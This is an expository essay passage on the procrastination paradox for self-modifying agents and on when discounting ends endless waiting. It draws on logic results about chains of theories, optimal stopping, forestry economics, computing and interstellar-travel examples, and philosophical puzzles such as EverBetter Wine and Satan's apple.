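An agent with T_n still cannot use this argument to approve an exact copy of itself. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a later MIRI workshop, lists Fallenstein's chain among the solutions that avoid both procrastination and the Löbian obstacle. It objects that the agent has to change its theory at every step just to remain trustworthy to its earlier versions. Even an agent that only waits at the button must change its program, since the next agent must use T_(n+1).

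The agent faces a similar difficulty if it writes a theorem in a notebook and reads it a week later while still using the same theory. It can tell that it must have proved the theorem, but it cannot infer from this that the theorem is true.

### How much trust an endless chain can support

Chains like Fallenstein's are older than the research on self-modifying agents. Łełyk and Walsh credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with proving that there is a computable endless chain of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is consistent. A chain is computable if a program can list its theories, and an agent would need such a program to know which theory its successor should use.

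Logicians have also studied sequences in which each theory proves more than the consistency of the next. A theory is 1-consistent if adding any true Π1 statement to it never produces a contradiction. Equivalently, it never proves a false statement of the form "there is a number with this checkable property". A theory is 2-consistent if it is also compatible with every true statement of the form "for every number n there is a number m such that this checkable condition holds".

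| What each theory proves about the next | Is there an endless computable chain? |
|---|---|
| It is consistent | Yes, and the theories can be sound |
| It is 1-consistent | Yes, with 1-consistent theories |
| It is 2-consistent | No, if the theories are 2-consistent |
| It is sound | Yes, but none of the theories is sound |

The results on 1-consistency and 2-consistency are from Pakhomov and Walsh's *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018). Their proof of the negative result starts with a computable chain of theories in which the first is 2-consistent and each proves that the next is 2-consistent. Let D be the statement that such a chain exists.

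1. Remove T_0. In the chain that is left, every theory still proves the next 2-consistent. This fact has the form "for every theory in the list, there is a proof".
2. Since T_0 is 2-consistent, adding this true fact to T_0 does not produce a contradiction.
3. T_0 also proves that T_1, which is now the first theory, is 2-consistent. So T_0 with the added fact proves D.
4. It follows that basic arithmetic together with D is consistent. But the argument for this used only basic arithmetic and D. So basic arithmetic with D proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. D is therefore false.

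The proof works because the chain without its first theory has the same description as the whole chain. Likewise, in the button problem, the agent at step 1 faces the same choice as the agent at step 0.

This argument also proves the 2013 theorem for computable chains. If every theory proves that the next is sound, it also proves that the next is 2-consistent. If one theory in the chain had the ordinary numbers as a model, it would be sound and therefore 2-consistent. The part of the chain starting with that theory would then be one that Pakhomov and Walsh have ruled out.

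For 1-consistency, the argument fails at the step that adds the fact about the shortened chain to T_0, because a 1-consistent theory may contradict a true statement of that form. Pakhomov and Walsh construct a chain of theories that counts down from a number p. Each theory includes the claim that a certain stronger theory proves a false existence statement, by a proof with the number p. No ordinary number is such a p. But each T_n proves that p is greater than n, so the number of steps left in the countdown, p − n, is never zero. The claim about p is false, but the theories prove no false statement of the kind that 1-consistency excludes.

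An agent with target (9) needs only its successor's theory to be consistent, which is the least demanding case in the table. The undiscounted claim that some agent will press is an existence statement, so trusting a successor's proof of it requires 1-consistency. An agent with a 1-consistent theory never proves that a press will come when none does. To rely on one another through the 1-consistent chain, undiscounted agents would also need facts about their successors' programs, such as whether each suggester finishes its search. Łełyk and Walsh do not discuss agents, and their theorems concern only what the theories prove about each other.

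Łełyk and Walsh's new results are about chains that no program can list. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) had asked whether the 2-consistent case might have a chain that a program can at least approximate by revising its guesses. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer for these more complicated chains depends on how one encodes a sequence of theories in arithmetic.

### Where the discount does not help

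Discounting cannot solve the problem for an agent whose theory has the full self-trust schema for itself, because such a theory is inconsistent. It proves (9) for waiting even when (9) amounts to 0.9 ≥ 1, and the verifier accepts the proof because every line follows from the axioms. A steeper discount makes no difference, since with γ = 0.01 the theory also proves that 0.01 ≥ 1. The theory proves that pressing is the best action as well, so the agent's action depends only on which proof the suggester returns.

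Restricting the schema to (9) does not solve this problem. By Löb's theorem, a theory with just that instance proves (9). If waiting is worse than pressing, (9) is false and the theory can refute it by calculation, so this one instance is enough to make the theory inconsistent. The discounted agent has to trust a successor whose theory differs from its own, as it does in Fallenstein's chain.

The choice of fallback action matters too. So far we have assumed that an agent without a proof presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares suggest "do nothing", which here means waiting, as a sensible fallback for a powerful program, since doing nothing is at least unlikely to destroy the world.

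With waiting as the fallback, the agent presses only if the suggester offers a proof that pressing is at least as good as waiting. Such a proof exists, because pressing now is worth 1 and nothing is worth more. But the verifier can only accept or reject the proofs it receives, so if every suggester returns an error, every agent waits and the value is 0, whatever the discount factor. In this case no theory proves anything false, and each agent does exactly as well as its fallback policy, which is all the design guarantees.

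The discount can still make pressing easier to justify. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that doing so is better than carrying on as it is. Fallenstein and Soares treat it as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. They find that it has trouble proving that any action is strictly better than this fallback, because it cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. A machine with an inconsistent theory might approve the best possible policy by luck.

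Without discounting, this possibility prevents the machine from proving that pressing now is strictly better, because a successor could happen to press later and also get 1. With discounting and equally good successors, no successor can get more than γ, so the machine can prove that pressing now is strictly better without knowing whether its theory is consistent. However, its suggester still has to find the proof.

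## When is it worth waiting for a better successor?

Even with a discount, an agent may have a good reason to wait if its successor will do the task better. To find out when, suppose that the quality q_n varies from step to step but is always positive, and that never doing the task is worth 0. Suppose also that the agents know every q_n in advance, since uncertainty about future improvement raises further problems.

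### Two rules for waiting

Take an agent at step n whose successor will certainly act if the agent waits. Acting now is worth q_n, and waiting is worth γ × q_(n+1). Waiting is therefore better when γ × q_(n+1) > q_n. In terms of the improvement ratio g, which is q_(n+1) divided by q_n, this gives the one-step rule:

Wait if g > 1/γ.

A more patient agent will wait for a smaller improvement. With γ = 0.9, the successor has to be more than 11.1 per cent better, compared with 5.3 per cent for γ = 0.95 and 1 per cent for γ = 0.99.

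The full rule compares all the steps instead of only the next one:

Act at the step with the largest present value w_n.

Later agents will agree with this choice. The value of acting at any later step, as seen from step n, is its value from step 0 divided by γ^n. Dividing every value by the same number doesn't change their order, so the agent at step n ranks the remaining steps as the agent at step 0 did. A constant discount factor guarantees this agreement, but some other ways of discounting do not.

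If a best step exists, an agent following the one-step rule is always right to wait, because it waits only when w_(n+1) is larger than w_n, which means step n can't be the best step. But it can be wrong to act, because a large improvement may come later. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the quality is 0.60 at steps 0, 1 and 2 and 0.90 from step 3 onwards. The first four present values are 0.600, 0.570, 0.542 and 0.772. Under the one-step rule, the agent acts at step 0 and gets 0.600, because the present value is lower at step 1. Under the full rule, it waits three steps and gets 0.772.

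In general, waiting k steps is better than acting now if q_(n+k) divided by q_n is greater than 1/γ^k. The improvement can arrive unevenly, as long as the total after k steps is large enough to make up for the whole delay.

Statisticians study the same choice in problems about when to stop collecting data, where they call the one-step rule the "1-stage look-ahead rule" or the myopic rule. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter, gives an example in which the reward for stopping is 1 at the first stage, 0 at the second, 2 at the third and 0 from then on. Someone following the myopic rule stops immediately and gets 1, but would get 2 by comparing stopping now with stopping at each later stage.

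The chapter also proves that the myopic rule is optimal if, once it recommends stopping, it would also recommend stopping at every later stage. For an endless problem, the theorem also needs the best value obtainable in the first J stages to approach the best value overall as J grows. A vanishing tail ensures this here, because the best value is then reached at a finite step. So if improvement slows steadily, the myopic rule is enough, since g stays below 1/γ once it falls below it.

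### Four success probabilities

Suppose the task can be attempted only once and is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The quality q_n is then the probability that an attempt at step n succeeds. Let this probability be 0.60 at step 0, 0.90 at step 1, 0.97 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 3. The table gives the present values for three discount factors.

| Step | Success probability | Improvement ratio to the next step | w_n with γ = 0.90 | w_n with γ = 0.95 | w_n with γ = 0.99 |
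|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.500 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.078 | 0.810 | 0.855 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 1.021 | 0.786 | 0.875 | 0.951 |
| 3 | 0.99 | at most 1.010 | 0.722 | 0.849 | 0.961 |

With γ = 0.95, waiting is justified only if the ratio is above 1.053. The agents at steps 0 and 1 therefore wait, and the agent at step 2 acts. This plan is worth 0.875 at the start, compared with 0.600 for acting immediately.

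The agent at step 2 can decide to act without knowing how good its successors will be. Acting is worth 0.97, while leaving the task to even a perfect successor is worth at most 0.95 after discounting. The agent at step 1 can get only 0.90 by acting, so whether it should wait depends on how good its successors will be.

With γ = 0.90, the agents wait only one step. With γ = 0.99, they wait three, and at step 3 waiting for even a perfect successor would be worth only as much as acting. The agent at step 0 would act only if the discount factor were below two-thirds, because the next agent is one and a half times as likely to succeed. It would then have a 40 per cent chance of failure.

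The case for waiting depends on the assumption that only one attempt is possible. If a failed attempt did no harm and a successor could try again, the agent at step 0 should try at once. It would have a 60 per cent chance of immediate success, and if it failed, its successors would be in the same position as if it had waited. Waiting for a better successor makes sense only when acting uses up some or all of the opportunity.

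### How long the wait can last

Suppose that no agent can do the task with a quality above some number q_max. If the agent at step 0 waits for an action at step n, and this is at least as good as acting now, then

γ^n × q_n ≥ q_0.

Since q_n is at most q_max, it follows that γ^n × q_max ≥ q_0. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

n ≤ ln(q_max/q_0) / ln(1/γ).

In the example with γ = 0.95, q_0 is 0.60 and q_max is 1. The bound is 0.511/0.0513, or about 9.96, so a rational wait lasts at most nine steps. The agents wait two. Waiting nine steps would be right if the success probability stayed at 0.60 through step 8 and then jumped to 1, because 0.95^9 is 0.630, which is more than 0.60. If the jump came one step later, waiting for it would be worth only 0.599, so the first agent should act.

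The bound also determines how far ahead the agent needs to look. An agent that checks the next nine steps can't miss a later improvement worth waiting for, so it avoids the one-step rule's mistake without checking infinitely many steps.

The longest justified wait grows only with the logarithm of the improvement, so even enormous improvements justify only moderate waits. With γ = 0.99, an agent whose successors might eventually do the task a thousand times better should wait at most 687 steps. If they might do it a million times better, the limit is 1,374 steps.

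Without a discount, ln(1/γ) is 0 and there is no limit on the wait. Suppose the success probabilities in the example kept rising towards 1 without reaching it. Each agent that doesn't discount would be right that its successor had a better chance, so each would wait and nobody would ever make an attempt. A cap on quality therefore ends the waiting only if there is also a discount.

When both are present, the waiting is deliberate and finite, and it is not the procrastination paradox. The agents reason backwards from an agent that has its own reason to act. In the example with γ = 0.95, the agent at step 2 acts because nothing later could be worth as much. The agents at steps 0 and 1 wait because they expect it to act. In the paradox, no agent has its own reason to press the button.

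Such a plan can also visibly fail, unlike the belief that keeps the undiscounted agents waiting at the button. If nobody has acted by the end of step 2, the first agent was wrong about its successors, and the agent at step 3 can see this. It should then act, since no later success could be worth more. The missed step reduces the present value from 0.875 to 0.849.

### Trees, computers and starships

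Economists have long used the same rule to decide when to fell a tree. If the interest rate is r per year, money received a year from now is worth 1/(1 + r) times as much as money received today. This fraction is the discount factor γ, so 1/γ is 1 + r, and under the one-step rule the owner leaves the tree standing as long as its value grows faster than the interest rate. At 5 per cent interest, the owner should keep a tree that will gain 8 per cent this year and fell one that will gain 4 per cent. Trees generally grow more slowly in proportion to their size as they age, so looking one year ahead is usually enough.

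This version of the rule, often associated with the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, covers a single tree. In 1849, the German forester Martin Faustmann worked out the value of land on which the owner replants after each felling. Waiting then also delays the next tree, because the old one occupies the land it would use. Gaffney (1957), in *Concepts of Financial Maturity of Timber and Other Assets*, gives this as the reason for felling earlier than the comparison with interest alone would suggest.

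The textbook section *A Time to Harvest* derives the size of the effect. If the owner fells every T years, a tree with value b(T) brings in a series of payments whose total present value is b(T)/(e^(rT) − 1), where r is now a continuously compounded rate. This total is largest when the tree's growth rate has fallen to

r / (1 − e^(−rT)).

At 5 per cent interest, the owner of a forest with a 20-year cycle should fell the trees when their growth drops to 7.9 per cent. With an 80-year cycle, the threshold is 5.1 per cent, which is so close to the interest rate that replanting hardly matters. Pressing the button corresponds to felling the single tree, since nothing is left to do afterwards. An agent that could go on to other tasks afterwards would have less reason to wait.

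Computing offers a case in which people might start too early. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, asked when an astronomer with a fixed budget should buy a computer and begin a long calculation. They assumed Moore's law in the form that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A job that would take N months on today's computer then takes N × 2^(−s/18) months on a computer bought s months from now, and it finishes after

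s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

Waiting longer increases the first term and reduces the second. At the start, a short wait of h months saves about N × (ln 2/18) × h months of computing, which is more than h if and only if N is greater than 18/ln 2, or about 26. So a job that would take less than 26 months should start now, and a longer one should wait until computers can do it in 26 months, which means waiting about 26 × ln(N/26) months.

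For example, a job that would take 41.2 months today should start in a year. It would then take 26 months and finish about 38 months from now, 3.25 months sooner than if it had started today. That saving is modest, but starting early gains surprisingly little too. By the same formula, a researcher with a 40-month job could do nothing for about two years and still finish as soon as if they had started immediately.

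The formula follows from the full rule even though it contains no discount factor. If the result is worth 1 when it arrives, its present value is γ raised to the power of the finishing time. The earliest finish therefore has the highest present value for every γ below 1, so a less patient astronomer would not start any sooner. It is never rational to wait longer than N months, the time the job would take today, because starting now gives a quality of γ^N and even an instant result would have a quality of 1.

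All this depends on the assumed rate of improvement. *Simulations* (2012), which makes the same calculation for scientists who run computer simulations, warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. If it failed today, the researcher with the 41.2-month job would gain nothing by waiting a year and would finish after 53.2 months.

A starship crew faces a similar choice between a slow ship now and a faster one later. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, describes an "incentive trap" in which a civilisation keeps postponing its voyages because any ship that leaves might be overtaken by a later, faster one. A crew that has left can't benefit from later progress because, as Kennedy (2013) points out, its technology stays the same. The idea appears earlier in A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story "Far Centaurus", in which travellers arrive after 500 years to find that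 people who left later have already settled there. Paul Gilster reports in *Growing Our Way to Centauri* (Centauri Dreams, 2006) that Marc Millis calls the problem "Zeno's paradox in reverse".

Kennedy's example is a journey of six light years to Barnard's Star. Centauri Dreams gives the travel time as 12,000 years at 150 kilometres per second and quotes Kennedy's assumption that the achievable speed doubles every 100 years. On that assumption, a crew that leaves a century from now would need only 6,000 years and would arrive almost 6,000 years before a crew that leaves now, so the earlier crew has a good reason to wait.

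But this reason doesn't last forever. The formula for computers applies again, with 100 years in place of 18 months. The break-even journey is 100/ln 2, or about 144 years, and the best wait is about 638 years. A ship that leaves after that wait arrives in about year 782. One that leaves a century later travels for only 72 years but arrives in about year 810, so it doesn't overtake the first. So the argument for leaving the journey to a later crew depends on the date, unlike the argument for waiting at the undiscounted button.

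These figures are close to Kennedy's result, which Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes as a wait of about 635 years followed by a journey of 145 years, with growth of 1.4 per cent a year. A quantity growing at that rate doubles in about 50 years rather than 100. The two calculations agree if the 1.4 per cent applies to the energy available for a launch, because speed rises only with the square root of energy. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) gives Kennedy's minimum total as 712 years, but the quoted figures add up to 780.

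Heller estimates much faster growth from historical speed records. Between an 1804 steam locomotive and the Voyager 1 spacecraft, the top speed doubled about every 15 years, which makes the break-even journey 21.6 years. At that rate, a journey that would take 100 years if it began today should start in about 33 years, and it would end about 55 years from now. Heller doesn't claim that this growth will continue, and it can't continue indefinitely, because no ship can travel faster than light. When he includes this limit, the best wait for a light probe that could now reach Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light years away, in 100 years falls slightly, from 33.1 to 32.8 years.

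A reader's comment on the Centauri Dreams article raised a more basic difficulty. In 1982, he had run a calculation for a year on a $100,000 machine, and a $400 home computer could later have done it in under two hours. But if everyone had waited for the cheaper computer, nobody would have bought the machines that paid for its development. The waiting rules take the future qualities as given, so they apply only if the improvement will still happen when the agents wait. An agent that counts on a better successor must make sure somebody does the work of improving it. Otherwise g stays at 1 and, with discounting, acting now is better.

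### Lessons without end

An online debate about discounting produced an example in which improving becomes a way of never starting. A man plans to play the board game go in a coffee shop forever. He gains 1 unit of utility for each win and loses 1 for each defeat. If he plays slowly, a game takes an hour and he wins 70 per cent of the time. If he plays fast, a game takes 20 minutes and he wins 60 per cent of the time. Fast play earns 0.6 units an hour and slow play earns 0.4, so he plays fast.

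A local professional offers lessons. Each week of lessons costs 50 units, keeps the player away from the coffee shop, and turns 1 per cent of his losses into wins. Without a discount, the benefit of a week's lessons adds up to an infinite amount over time, while what he gives up is finite, so he should take the lessons. But the same argument applies at the end of every week, since he still loses some games. He therefore keeps paying for lessons and never plays again.

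The participant who proposed the example described discounting as the standard way to avoid this result. Suppose the player has time for 120 fast games a week, which earn 24 units before any lessons. The first week of lessons costs him these 24 units plus the fee of 50, and raises his later earnings by 0.96 units a week. With a weekly discount factor of 0.98, the increase has a present value of 47 units, which is less than the cost of 74, so he plays. With a factor of 0.999, the increase is worth 959 units, so he takes the lessons.

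Each further week of lessons is less attractive, because he has fewer losses left to turn into wins and his playing time is worth more. With the factor of 0.999, he stops after 182 weeks and returns to the coffee shop, where he wins about 94 per cent of his games. With a factor of 0.9999, he stops after 403 weeks. The discount ends the lessons in both cases because his win rate can't exceed 100 per cent. A student whose earnings could grow without limit might never have a reason to stop.

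## When does waiting never end despite the discount?

A discount ended the go player's lessons because his win rate had a ceiling. Suppose instead that quality has no ceiling and that every successor does the task better than the agent before it by the same ratio g. The quality at step n is then q_0 × g^n, and its present value is

w_n = q_0 × (γg)^n.

Each step of delay multiplies the present value by γg, so the outcome depends on whether γg is below, equal to or above 1. The table gives one example of each case, with γ = 0.8 and q_0 = 1.

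| Improvement ratio g | γg | w_1 | w_2 | w_10 | w_50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.50 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 6.19 | 9,100 |

With g = 1.10, the agent at step 0 acts. Its fiftieth successor would do the task 117 times as well, but a success that late is worth only 0.002 at step 0. So the agent may have no reason to wait even if quality grows without limit.

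When g = 1.25, the original tie returns. Each successor is 25 per cent better, and the discount exactly cancels that gain because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The undiscounted button is the same case with γ and g both equal to 1. In both cases, all the agents may wait forever.

An exact tie is unlikely, but a small change in γ from one side of it to the other reverses the agent's choice. If g is 1.25, an agent with γ = 0.79 acts at once, while one with γ = 0.81 has a reason to wait at every step.

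With g = 1.50, each step of delay raises the present value by 20 per cent. If the task had to be done by step 100, it would be right to wait until then, and the task would be worth about 83 million at the start. Without a deadline, acting at the next step is always worth more than acting now. Agents that decide by this comparison never act and get 0, although the first of them could have had 1 by acting at once.

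The agents can do even worse if waiting carries a penalty, a variant from an online essay on such problems. Suppose each agent in the last example loses 0.1 by waiting. At step 0, waiting one step is worth 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1, still more than 1, and the advantage of waiting is larger at every later step, so the agents wait forever. Their discounted penalties add up to 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5, so they end up with −0.5.

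No discount factor prevents endless waiting at every rate of improvement. A factor of 0.5 fails if each successor is more than twice as good as the agent before it, and a factor of 0.1 fails if each is more than ten times as good.

### Present values that approach a limit

An agent can wait forever even if the present value of acting stays below a fixed limit. Suppose w_0, w_1, w_2 and so on are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16, approaching 1 without reaching it. The agent at step 9 could get 0.999 by acting, but its successor could get slightly more, so under the one-step rule it waits. The same is true at every other step, so there is no best step at which to act.

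These values already include the discount. With γ = 0.9, the undiscounted qualities are 0.5, 0.83, 1.08 and 1.29 for steps 0 to 3, and about 194 at step 50. If these values were the undiscounted qualities instead, the present values would be 0.5, 0.675, 0.709 and 0.683 and would keep falling, so the agent at step 2 would act.

### Endless waiting requires unbounded quality

In all these cases of endless waiting with a discount, quality grows without bound. This is always so if γ is constant and below 1, q_0 is positive, and the agents are right about the quality at every step. To see why, suppose that every agent waits and expects waiting to be worth at least as much as acting.

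1. What the agent at step 0 expects from waiting is an average of the present values of later successes, and of 0 in case nobody acts. An average can't be higher than every value in it. So there is some later step m at which w_m is at least w_0.
2. The agent at step m also waits, so there is a still later step at which the present value is at least w_m. Repeating this gives an endless series of steps, and at each of them the present value is at least w_0, which equals q_0.
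3. If n is a step in this series, γ^n × q_n ≥ q_0, and therefore q_n ≥ q_0/γ^n. As n grows, q_0/γ^n exceeds any number, so quality has no upper bound.

The last inequality also shows how large the improvement has to be. With γ = 0.9, some agent after step 100 would have to do the task more than 37,000 times as well as the first agent.

However, waiting can still end when quality grows without bound, as the example with g = 1.10 shows. For waiting never to end, quality must also grow fast enough to offset the discount.

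### How every step can be right and the plan wrong

In their 1965 book on the mathematics of gambling, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage distinguished two properties of a plan that explain the failure. Let M_n be the value, as seen from step 0, that is still available at step n if nobody has acted. It is the smallest number that no present value from step n onwards exceeds. An agent can get this value, or come as close to it as it likes, by choosing when to act from step n onwards.

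A plan is thrifty if none of its choices reduces the value available. It is equalizing if the value it has not yet collected shrinks to zero as the plan goes on. A plan that is thrifty but not equalizing may never collect any of its value.

| Present values | Plan | Thrifty? | Equalizing? | Value collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, … | Wait forever | Yes | No | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, … | Act at step 5 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
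| 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, … | Wait forever | Yes | No | 0 |
| 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, … | Act at step 5 | No | Yes | 63/64 |
| 1, 0.9, 0.81, … | Wait forever | No | Yes | 0 |

If M_0 is finite, a plan is optimal exactly when it has both properties. Under a thrifty plan, the value collected by step n and the value still available after step n add up to M_0, so the plan collects all of M_0 if and only if the value still available shrinks to zero. A plan that isn't thrifty gives up some value that it can't recover.

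The step-by-step argument for waiting checks only that the plan is thrifty, meaning that no step gives up value. This is enough when the tail vanishes, because every plan is then equalizing, meaning that it leaves no value uncollected in the limit. The one-step comparison was therefore safe for the discounted button. When present values rise towards 1, no plan is both thrifty and equalizing, because acting at any step gives up a little value and waiting forever collects nothing. When γg is above 1, the value still available, M_n, is infinite at every step, and the agents never collect any of it.

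The argument also leaves out what the successors will actually do. If an agent knew that none of its successors would act, it would prefer to act itself, since any positive value is better than nothing. So if the agents predicted one another correctly, they couldn't all wait forever.

But if the present value rises at every step, no other pattern of choices is stable either. Suppose the agent at step 5 would act. This is its best choice only if no later agent would act. But then the agent at step 6 would have no later agent to rely on either, so it would act too, and the agent at step 5 should have left the task to it. Choosing at random doesn't help when the values approach 1. Each agent would have to expect at least as much as any later agent could get, and therefore at least 1, but an average of values below 1 is always below 1.

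### A wine, a trust and a button that pays more later

Philosophers have discussed several cases in which waiting always seems better. The cases differ mainly in how fast the reward grows, which determines whether a discount would help.

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle that John Pollock published in the journal *Noûs* in 1983. Ordinary wine improves for some years and then goes bad, so there is a best time to drink it. The puzzle is when to drink EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever.

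Without a discount, the owner has no best time to drink the wine. Whether a discount creates one depends on how fast the wine improves, which the puzzle doesn't specify. The owner will eventually reach a best time if the wine approaches some perfect taste or improves by the same amount every year. There is still no best time if the wine keeps improving by a yearly percentage that outweighs the discount.

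The same online essay describes a button that gives an agent t units of utility if it presses the button at time t. Without a discount, waiting always increases the reward, so the agent waits forever and gets nothing. A constant discount ends the wait, even though the reward has no upper bound. Waiting from t to t + 1 multiplies the reward by (t + 1)/t, which is more than 1/γ only while t is less than γ/(1 − γ). The best times to press are tied at 9 and 10 when γ = 0.9, and at 99 and 100 when γ = 0.99. Discounting isn't a general solution, according to the essay, because an agent still waits forever if the reward grows faster than the discount reduces it.

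*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) describes a case with the same growth. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. As the man leaves Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell, and repeats the offer every evening. If a day in Heaven counts as 1 and a day in Hell as −1, leaving after n deals is worth n. But the man accepts every deal, so he stays in Hell forever.

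With a daily discount factor of 0.99, he would not wait forever. Each new deal postpones all the days in Heaven he has already earned, so he gives up more with each deal. If refusing a deal ends the offers, he does best to accept 20 deals and then leave for 40 days in Heaven.

Arntzenius and colleagues don't discuss this remedy. They trace his mistake to judging each deal without considering which later deals he will accept. The agents that wait at every step make the same mistake if they count the value of a later success without considering whether anyone will bring it about.

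The charitable trust is a more practical case. Clark (2012), in *Paradoxes from A to Z*, credits Cliff Landesman with drawing attention to it in a 1995 article. The trust's money is meant to fight famine and poverty, and it grows somewhat faster than they do. The later the trust pays out, the more people it can help, but if it never pays out, it helps nobody.

Suppose the trust grows by 5 per cent a year, the cost of ending famine and poverty grows by 3 per cent a year, and the trust can pay 1 per cent of this cost today. The share it can pay then grows by 1.94 per cent a year and reaches 100 per cent after 240 years. If money beyond the full cost adds no value, quality has a ceiling, and a trustee with a yearly discount factor of 0.995 waits 240 years and then spends the money. A trustee with a factor of 0.98 spends it now, because the discount is larger than the growth in the share.

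If more money always did proportionately more good, there would be no ceiling, and the patient trustee with the factor of 0.995 would wait forever because γg would be 1.014. So the trustee waits forever only if the trust's purpose has no point of completion.

### What to choose when no option is best

Clark doesn't apply a discount to the trust. He concludes that the trustees can't maximise its value, because there is no maximum, and should choose an option that is good enough. He singles out the date when the trust has grown large enough to wipe out famine and poverty. He grants that it could do more good by growing for longer, but thinks that stopping then is defensible because the trust has achieved its aim.

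Arntzenius and colleagues agree that the question "What should I do?" has no single answer when no option is best. They imagine that God lets you choose any finite lifespan. If longer lives are always better but their value approaches a limit, they suggest picking a very large number, which brings you close to the limit. Similarly, an agent offered payoffs of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on falls less than 0.001 short of the limit if it acts at step 9. If the value of a longer life has no limit, they think even this vague advice is unavailable and one can only rank the choices, with two years better than one and three better still.

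Pollock later argued that one can almost always improve a plan by adding steps that serve some further goal, so there is usually no best plan. He concluded that rational agents should adopt good plans and replace them when they find better ones. This advice alone wouldn't ensure that the owner of EverBetter Wine ever drinks it, because the owner could replace a plan to drink it in ten years with a plan to drink it in eleven, and keep doing so.

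The online essay also concludes that there is no optimal procedure, since any stopping rule does better if it stops a little later. It recommends avoiding unbounded utility functions. But a bound isn't enough without a discount. In the essay's own example, a button yields 1 − (1/2)^t, which stays below 1 but always increases with t. Arntzenius and colleagues would accept a ban on unbounded utility only as a last resort, because it looks like an arbitrary restriction on what decision theory covers.

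Arntzenius and colleagues reject the idea that each wait is rational but the whole sequence is irrational. They argue that people make individual decisions at particular times, and that a rule that judged only whole sequences would give them no reason to choose differently at any of those times.

They defend this view with a puzzle about an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take as many pieces as she likes, but she has to leave the Garden if she takes infinitely many. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. Whatever else she takes, she does better to take piece 1 as well, because it gives her more apple and one extra piece never changes whether she has to leave. The same is true of every other piece, but if she takes them all, she has to leave.

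This reasoning would work if there were finitely many pieces. Some combination would then be best, and it would have to include piece 1, because adding that piece would improve any combination without it. With infinitely many pieces, there is no best combination, so this argument doesn't apply. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if Eve chooses all her pieces at once, rationality doesn't require her to take a piece just because taking it is better whatever else she does.

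Suppose instead that she has to choose one piece at a time, can't commit herself in advance, and is sure that her present choice won't influence her later ones. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is then rationally required to take every piece. In their view, she has made no mistake and loses the Garden because she can't commit herself.

Waiting agents are in a better position than Eve, because waiting is better only if somebody acts later. An agent that expects all its successors to wait therefore has a good reason to act, whereas Eve has a reason to take the next piece even if she expects to take all the others. Small accidents also affect the two cases differently. Suppose that at each step there is an independent one-in-ten-million chance of doing the opposite of what was planned. Eve is certain to take infinitely many pieces even if she has decided to refuse them all, while if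 the agents have all decided to wait, one of them is certain to act eventually.

An agent that writes its successor's program may also be able to commit it to acting at a particular step. It could write a chain of successors that are sure to act at step 1,000, whatever they then believe about waiting longer. This would prevent endless waiting, but the first agent would still have to choose the step, and acting at step 1,001 would be better than acting at step 1,000.

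These cases differ from the philosopher Warren Quinn's better-known puzzle of the self-torturer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, each giving a slightly stronger electric current than the last. Every week, he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to move up. Yet he would rather stop at 0 than reach 1,000, where he would be in terrible pain.

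His preferences form a loop, so he can't rank the settings from best to worst even though there are only 1,001 of them. The waiting agents can rank their options, since they prefer acting later to acting earlier and acting at any time to never acting. But their ranking has no best option, though it would have one if they had only 1,001 steps in which to act.

### Mistaken optimism about successors

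Few real tasks can improve at a constant rate forever. Agents that discount are more likely to wait too long because they expect an improvement that doesn't come.

Suppose quality has levelled off at 1 and γ is 0.9. Each agent wrongly believes that its successor will be 20 per cent better and that no improvement will follow. It therefore expects its successor to act and values waiting at 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. Acting now is worth only 1, so it waits. The successor is no better, but it has the same belief about the next agent, so it waits too, and if this continues, nobody ever acts.

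In this example, quality has an upper bound both in reality and in every agent's forecast. Each agent intends to wait only one step, but a new one-step wait begins at every step, so the waiting never ends. The proof that endless waiting requires unbounded quality doesn't apply, because the agents are wrong about quality.

The agent at step 1 already has evidence against the forecast. It can see that its quality is 1, not 1.2, and that it isn't about to act as its predecessor expected.

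Discounting makes an optimistic agent's forecast testable because waiting is worthwhile only if the improvement comes soon enough. If acting now is worth 1 and γ = 0.9, a 20 per cent improvement is worth 1.08 at the next step but only 0.972 a step later. An agent that expects the improvement some day but cannot say when should therefore act now. Even a tenfold improvement justifies waiting at most 21 steps, so an agent waiting for one will know by then whether its forecast was right.

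To use this evidence, though, an agent needs a way to measure its quality without doing the task, such as a trial on a similar problem. It also needs a record of what its predecessors expected and achieved. Without that record, it knows only that its own quality is 1, which doesn't rule out an improvement at the next step. Finally, it has to apply the record to its own forecast, because it could admit that every earlier forecast was wrong and still believe that its successor will be the exception.

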